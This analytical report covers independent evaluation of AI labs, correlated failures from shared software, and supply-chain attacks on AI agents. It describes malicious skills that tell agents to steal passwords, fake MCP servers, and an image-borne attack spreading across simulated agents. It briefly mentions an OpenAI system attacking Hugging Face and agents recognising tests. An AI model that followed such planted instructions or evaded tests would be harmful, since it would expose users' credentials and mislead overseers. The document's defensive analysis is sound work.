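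The value of access was clear in November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an Anthropic report. The public version said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Without access to that version, nobody outside the company could have pointed out how close the estimate was to two.

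But readers still couldn't check most of the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, a broader power than the October announcement described. METR could tell readers that evidence was missing and which of its conclusions depended on it, a warning that a SOC 2 customer may not get.

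In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. They also share a building with some of those people. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, so the comparison to banking makes the arrangement look better than it is. METR once described its role more modestly, saying in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

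Critics of OpenAI's programme focus on how little the assessors can see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

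*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but for other findings a delay mainly lets the company announce the problem and the solution together.

The assessors negotiated some protection against their work being used only as a seal of approval. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a four-month project by a team of six, treats the right to explain its own limits as essential. This information helps readers judge whether a clean result came from a thorough search or a narrow one. Patients could not tell from TÜV Rheinland's certificates that nobody had tested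 an implant.

None of these arrangements prevents a company from inviting only evaluators it likes. AI companies could pay into a common fund that assigned evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, but few groups have the necessary skills, and one of them, METR, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Back-checks would be difficult too, because a second team would need to see the same confidential evidence.

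### How agents differ from factories

A certificate could be honest and still describe a version of an agent that is no longer in use. A factory's boiler will probably still be there at next year's inspection, but an agent may have changed many times by then. If the travel company changes its assistant's model, instructions or tools every two weeks, it will have run about 26 versions by the next annual audit, and six or seven between the quarterly tests that AIUC-1 requires.

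The company could retest after every change instead of on a fixed date. At £5,000 a test, 26 changes a year would cost £130,000. Most companies would therefore need a cheaper check for small changes, such as rerunning a few hundred standard bookings, and would save the full test for a new model or payment tool.

For companies that train models, testing can also come too late. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an evaluator who receives only the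 finished model can't examine those.

Surprise is also harder to achieve, because an agent may recognise a test from its contents even if the tester kept the date secret.

Gujarat's auditors also had the simple task of measuring airborne particles against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar results, so a large gap suggests that one of them is careless or lying. METR had no such limit to apply at Anthropic. Much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it. Disagreement between two evaluators therefore wouldn't show that either was dishonest. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

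Ordinary products such as the travel assistant are easier to check, because a booking either matches what the customer wanted or doesn't. They are also easier to check than factories, because software can record everything it does, while smoke disperses. An independent tester could choose 300 of last month's bookings at random and compare each one with the customer's request, and neither the agent nor the company could have prepared for the check. To catch a company that edited its logs, the tester could compare them with airline and hotel records.

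## Whether shared protocols make failures happen together

Suppose 1,000 travel companies each run an AI assistant that has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 10 assistants fail in a typical year. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so a year with more than 20 failures should occur less than once in 500 years.

Now suppose all 1,000 assistants depend on one code library, which has a 1% chance of failing each year. The average is still 10 failures a year, but in 99 years out of 100 there are none, and in the other year all 1,000 assistants fail. Insurers and rebooking services that could easily cope with 20 failures could not cope with 1,000.

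Adding more companies makes a bad year milder only if their failures are independent:

| Companies | Average failures a year | Average failures in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, independent | 10 | About 19 (1.9%) |
| 1,000, one shared part | 10 | 1,000 (100%) |
| 100,000, independent | 1,000 | About 1,085 (1.1%) |
| 100,000, one shared part | 1,000 | 100,000 (100%) |

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) derives a similar result for agents built on the same AI model: adding more agents cannot reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level. Real companies fall between the two extremes because they share some parts and write others themselves.

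### How spread and repair change the result

Failures can also cluster because one causes the next. If each failure causes R further failures on average, and R is less than 1, then:

```
total failures = initial failures ÷ (1 − R)
```

If each failure causes an average of R more, 10 initial failures lead to a total of 20 when R is 0.5 and 100 when R is 0.9. Once R reaches 1, failures can keep spreading until there are no more companies to affect. Giving each agent only the access it needs, known as least privilege, lowers R because an attacker who takes over an agent can then reach less.

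The model can also include the benefit of a shared repair. Suppose that when companies write their own code, each company with a fault stays exposed for 300 days because few people look for the fault. Ten such companies add up to 3,000 company-days of exposure a year. With a shared library, a fault exposes all 1,000 companies, but the maintainers publish a fix and companies install it after 30 days on average. This happens in only one year out of 100, so the average is 0.01 × 1,000 × 30 = 300 company-days a year, a tenth as much as with separate code. But in the year it happens, the total is 30,000 company-days, ten times as much as with separate code.

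A shared standard is therefore safer on average if defenders find its faults first and companies install fixes quickly. It is more dangerous if attackers need only hours, or if the harm is hard to undo. Installing an update quickly can make things worse if the update is faulty or malicious.

### Four failures of shared software

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. It went unnoticed for two years before its disclosure in April 2014, although about half a million websites depended on the faulty code. The maintainers released a fix the same day, but thieves still used the flaw to take about 900 taxpayers' social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. Two months later, one researcher scanned for the flaw and found about 300,000 servers still vulnerable.

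Log4Shell, a flaw in a very common logging library, followed in December 2021. The first fix was incomplete, so companies had to update again. A US government review board concluded in 2022 that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had predicted, but that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The update was for software that companies had installed to make their computers safer. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but companies spent days repairing many of the machines by hand. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion.

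About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers had noticed the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. A different team later found a way to exploit them with the help of AI.

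Attackers made their first attempts four days before the fix (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). A researcher had seen 35 attacks succeed on decoy servers he had set up to make the attack easier, but there was no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. A likely reason is that no public attack method yet worked reliably on a standard PHP server (CrowdSec, *PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026).

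The response itself caused some disruption. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks went offline even though officials there knew of no successful attack. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of mass attacks doesn't prove that it did, because the rush to update may have helped prevent them. PHP is still the best recent example of a shared repair working in time, though the difficulty of the attack gave defenders more time.

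### Two attacks through LiteLLM

The best-documented agent-related incidents involve LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets a company use more than 100 AI models through one interface. It can also connect agents to MCP tools and to other agents over A2A. The gateway stores the secret keys for all these services, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

In early 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the newest version of Trivy, which gave the attackers a way to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. On 24 March they put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. These versions copied passwords and keys from the computers that installed them.

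Estimates of the exposure differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the package. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The rates are fairly close, at about 800 and 1,000 a minute, so the totals differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. Neither count shows how many companies installed the malware, because one company's build system may download a package hundreds of times.

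The attack spread quickly because 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version. The rest had "pinned" LiteLLM, meaning they had fixed the version they would accept. Many users had never chosen LiteLLM. An agent framework could install it as one of its own components (The Hacker News, 2026).

In August, researchers analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data. GitGuardian (2026) reports that it contained secrets from 118,829 automated build jobs, which the security company Hudson Rock traced to 2,488 organisations. Many other records had no name attached, so nobody could warn their owners. These figures cover the whole campaign, including victims the attackers reached through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. According to Cyber Daily, CloudSEK, another company that studied the data, cautions that some organisations on its own list may not have been compromised.

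There is much less evidence of actual harm. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* names six victims, including Cisco, the European Commission and Mercor, a start-up that supplies people to train AI models. Mercor confirmed that it was affected. The thieves reportedly took about four terabytes of its data, including the Social Security numbers and biometric data of more than 40,000 contractors. Hudson Rock calls its explanation of how the attackers got into each organisation only "likely", so some of these breaches may have had other causes.

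Three days later, the attackers published malicious versions of a different package, from the telecoms company Telnyx. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use stolen publishing keys to poison another package, which then collects more keys. In the model's terms, each new package adds to R.

LiteLLM suffered a separate attack on 21 October. In May, an employee had accidentally published a file containing an administrative key. The team deleted the file within about three hours but never cancelled the key, and an attacker used it to take over the release process. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that the project's official pipeline built and signed the malicious version. A user who checked the signature would therefore have found nothing wrong.

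That version stayed on PyPI for less than two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach.

PyPI recommends waiting about three days before installing a new version, which would have protected users from both attacks. But the same wait for the PHP fixes would have left servers vulnerable while the attempts multiplied. Companies therefore need a separate rule for security fixes, and PyPI notes that some update tools already exempt them from the wait. Pinning also has limits. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests in which pinned MCP servers still installed new versions of the components they relied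 on.

### MCP libraries, tool packages and skill directories

One of the first known malicious MCP servers was postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email. In September 2025, its developer added a line that secretly copied every message to an outside address. Koi Security, which discovered this, estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package. It disappeared from the public library after about a week, but this didn't delete the copies people had already installed.

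A flaw in MCP's official SDKs has a much larger estimated reach. The SDKs can start an MCP server on the user's computer by running a command. If an application lets a stranger influence that command, the stranger can run other programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports OX Security's estimate that up to 200,000 installations could be vulnerable, but there is no matching count of victims.

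Anthropic told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected" and declined to change the protocol, Tom's Hardware reported. The feature is meant to start local programs, and a careful application would not let strangers choose the command. One change to a shared protocol can usually fix a weakness for every company that uses it, but Anthropic's decision meant that each developer had to add a check.

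Some skill directories let anyone publish a skill, which is a package of instructions that teaches an agent to do a task. On skills.sh, attackers copied popular skills, waited for people to install the copies, and then added instructions to steal passwords. One family of these skills had 1.7 million installations, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. That figure isn't a count of separate users, and the researchers couldn't say how many people lost anything. The directory removed the skills, but users have to delete the ones they installed.

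The number of malicious skills is growing, but their share of the total may be falling. Paubox reports that between March and May 2026, the number of skills researchers had scanned grew from 60,000 to almost 900,000, while the number of malicious ones grew from about 600 to more than 3,000. The malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%. An agent that installs skills at random would therefore be less likely to pick a malicious one than before, but attackers try to get their skills installed more often than chance would predict.

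| Incident | Exposed | Known harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | About 300 organisations (estimate) | Copied emails, number unknown | Package gone in about a week |
| LiteLLM and Trivy, March 2026 | 2,488 organisations identified in stolen data | Six named breaches, some with uncertain causes | LiteLLM blocked in about 2.5 hours; victims had to replace their keys |
| Command flaw in MCP SDKs, 2026 | Up to 200,000 installations (estimate) | No count | No change to the protocol |
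| skills.sh, August 2026 | 1.7 million installations of one family | No count | Removed from the directory; users must delete copies |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 49,000 downloads | Attackers tried stolen keys; no count of victims | Blocked in under two hours; victims had to replace their keys |

An agent's own safeguards can do little against this kind of attack, as the newest case shows. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as cryptocurrency tools and launched their malware before the agent made its first tool call, so a prompt asking the user to approve each call would have come too late.

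### What a protocol, a library, a model and a certificate each put at risk

Companies that use the same protocol follow the same rules, but they may run different code. If the rules leave out a necessary check, some developers will add it anyway, so a flaw in MCP would rarely affect every product equally. Such a flaw would also be slow to fix, as the gradual spread of MCP's July revision suggests.

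A shared library makes failures far more alike than a shared protocol does, because every user of a given version runs the same code. All the large incidents described above, from Heartbleed to LiteLLM, came through shared code or its updates rather than a protocol's rules. Only the affected versions do damage, so companies that had pinned an older LiteLLM escaped in March. The official MCP SDKs fall between a shared protocol and a shared library, since the maintainers built the same behaviour into all of them.

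Failures caused by a shared model are less uniform than failures caused by a shared protocol. Two assistants built on the same model may react differently to the same trap because they have different instructions and tools. But the developer of an assistant can't find or repair the fault in the model, and switching to another supplier may not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Attacks carry over from one model to another less reliably than these errors do, as the reruns in the Gray Swan competition showed.

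A shared model can also lead many companies to the same bad library. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents, drawing on their training data, install abandoned MCP servers. Thousands of programmers working independently could end up with the same unpatched flaw because they asked the same model for help.

A certificate isn't software, but if it is wrong, the buyers who rely on it make the same mistake about whom to trust. There is no large example for agents yet, but a flaw in Trusted Publishing, which the JavaScript package registry npm uses to confirm where packages come from, left more than 1,500 packages open to attack at once (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

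Withdrawing a bad certificate can cause further disruption. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. They created hundreds of false ones, and somebody used them to spy on about 300,000 people in Iran. When browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, the Dutch government had to replace the certificates on its own sites, including certificates that had nothing wrong with them. Similarly, if 500 travel companies held an agent certificate that turned out to be worthless, they could all lose their corporate customers in the same week.

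### Attacks and errors that spread among agents

In experiments, attacks can spread quickly from one agent to another. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents that talked in pairs and shared images. The researchers planted one malicious image with a single agent. After about 30 rounds of conversation, almost all the agents were producing harmful output. All the agents ran on the same model, which is now old, and kept in memory the images they received. Agents from different makers would probably have stopped some of the spread.

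Ordinary mistakes spread too, and how much they reduce performance depends heavily on how the agents are arranged. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang and colleagues put faulty agents into small teams. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams where one agent supervised the others, but by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other arrangements they tried. A protocol such as A2A, which only carries messages, permits all three arrangements.

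The LiteLLM attacks spread in a more familiar way, through stolen passwords and automatic installation, and didn't require one agent to persuade another. The experiments therefore show what could happen if many similar agents talk freely across company boundaries, but not how often it will happen.

### What financial authorities say about common dependence

Financial authorities have studied this problem more closely than most, because banks that rely on the same supplier can all get into trouble together. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, found that outside suppliers provided a third of firms' AI applications. When firms named their suppliers, the top three accounted for 44% of those named for models and 73% of those named for cloud computing. These figures show concentration but don't measure how hard it would be for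 a bank to switch suppliers.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned in April 2025 that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. A shared error in judging loans could build up for years before anyone noticed, unlike an outage at a supplier, which every bank would notice immediately.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that existing tools for protecting the financial system address human failure but not failures that arise when agents interact. It overstates the contrast by claiming that correlated behaviour among people is always intentional, since investors often panic together without planning to. But agents built on similar models could react the same way within seconds, leaving supervisors less time to step in.

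Supervisors have begun to oversee suppliers directly. In November 2025, EU authorities named 19 technology companies as critical to finance, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any maintainer of an open-source library. Yet TechRadar (2026) reported that the London Stock Exchange Group and the reinsurer Munich Re were among the organisations with exposed credentials after the March attack. This suggests that an insurer could be hit by the same event as the customers it insures, though it doesn't prove that thieves broke into either company.

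### Whether any incident has been systemic

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) explains that systemic risk in finance originally meant the possible collapse of a whole market or financial system. No agent incident so far has come close to that. Payments kept working after both LiteLLM attacks, and no essential service is known to have stopped because of them.

The March campaign comes closer to meeting the broader definition, since it exposed secrets from thousands of organisations and spread from Trivy to LiteLLM to Telnyx. Mercor plausibly suffered more harm than it had planned for, as it lost a great deal of sensitive data and Meta paused a major contract with it. For most of the other organisations, nobody has published evidence of any loss. The campaign therefore fell just short of this definition, and it was caused by stolen credentials and poisoned code rather than a flaw in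 MCP or A2A.
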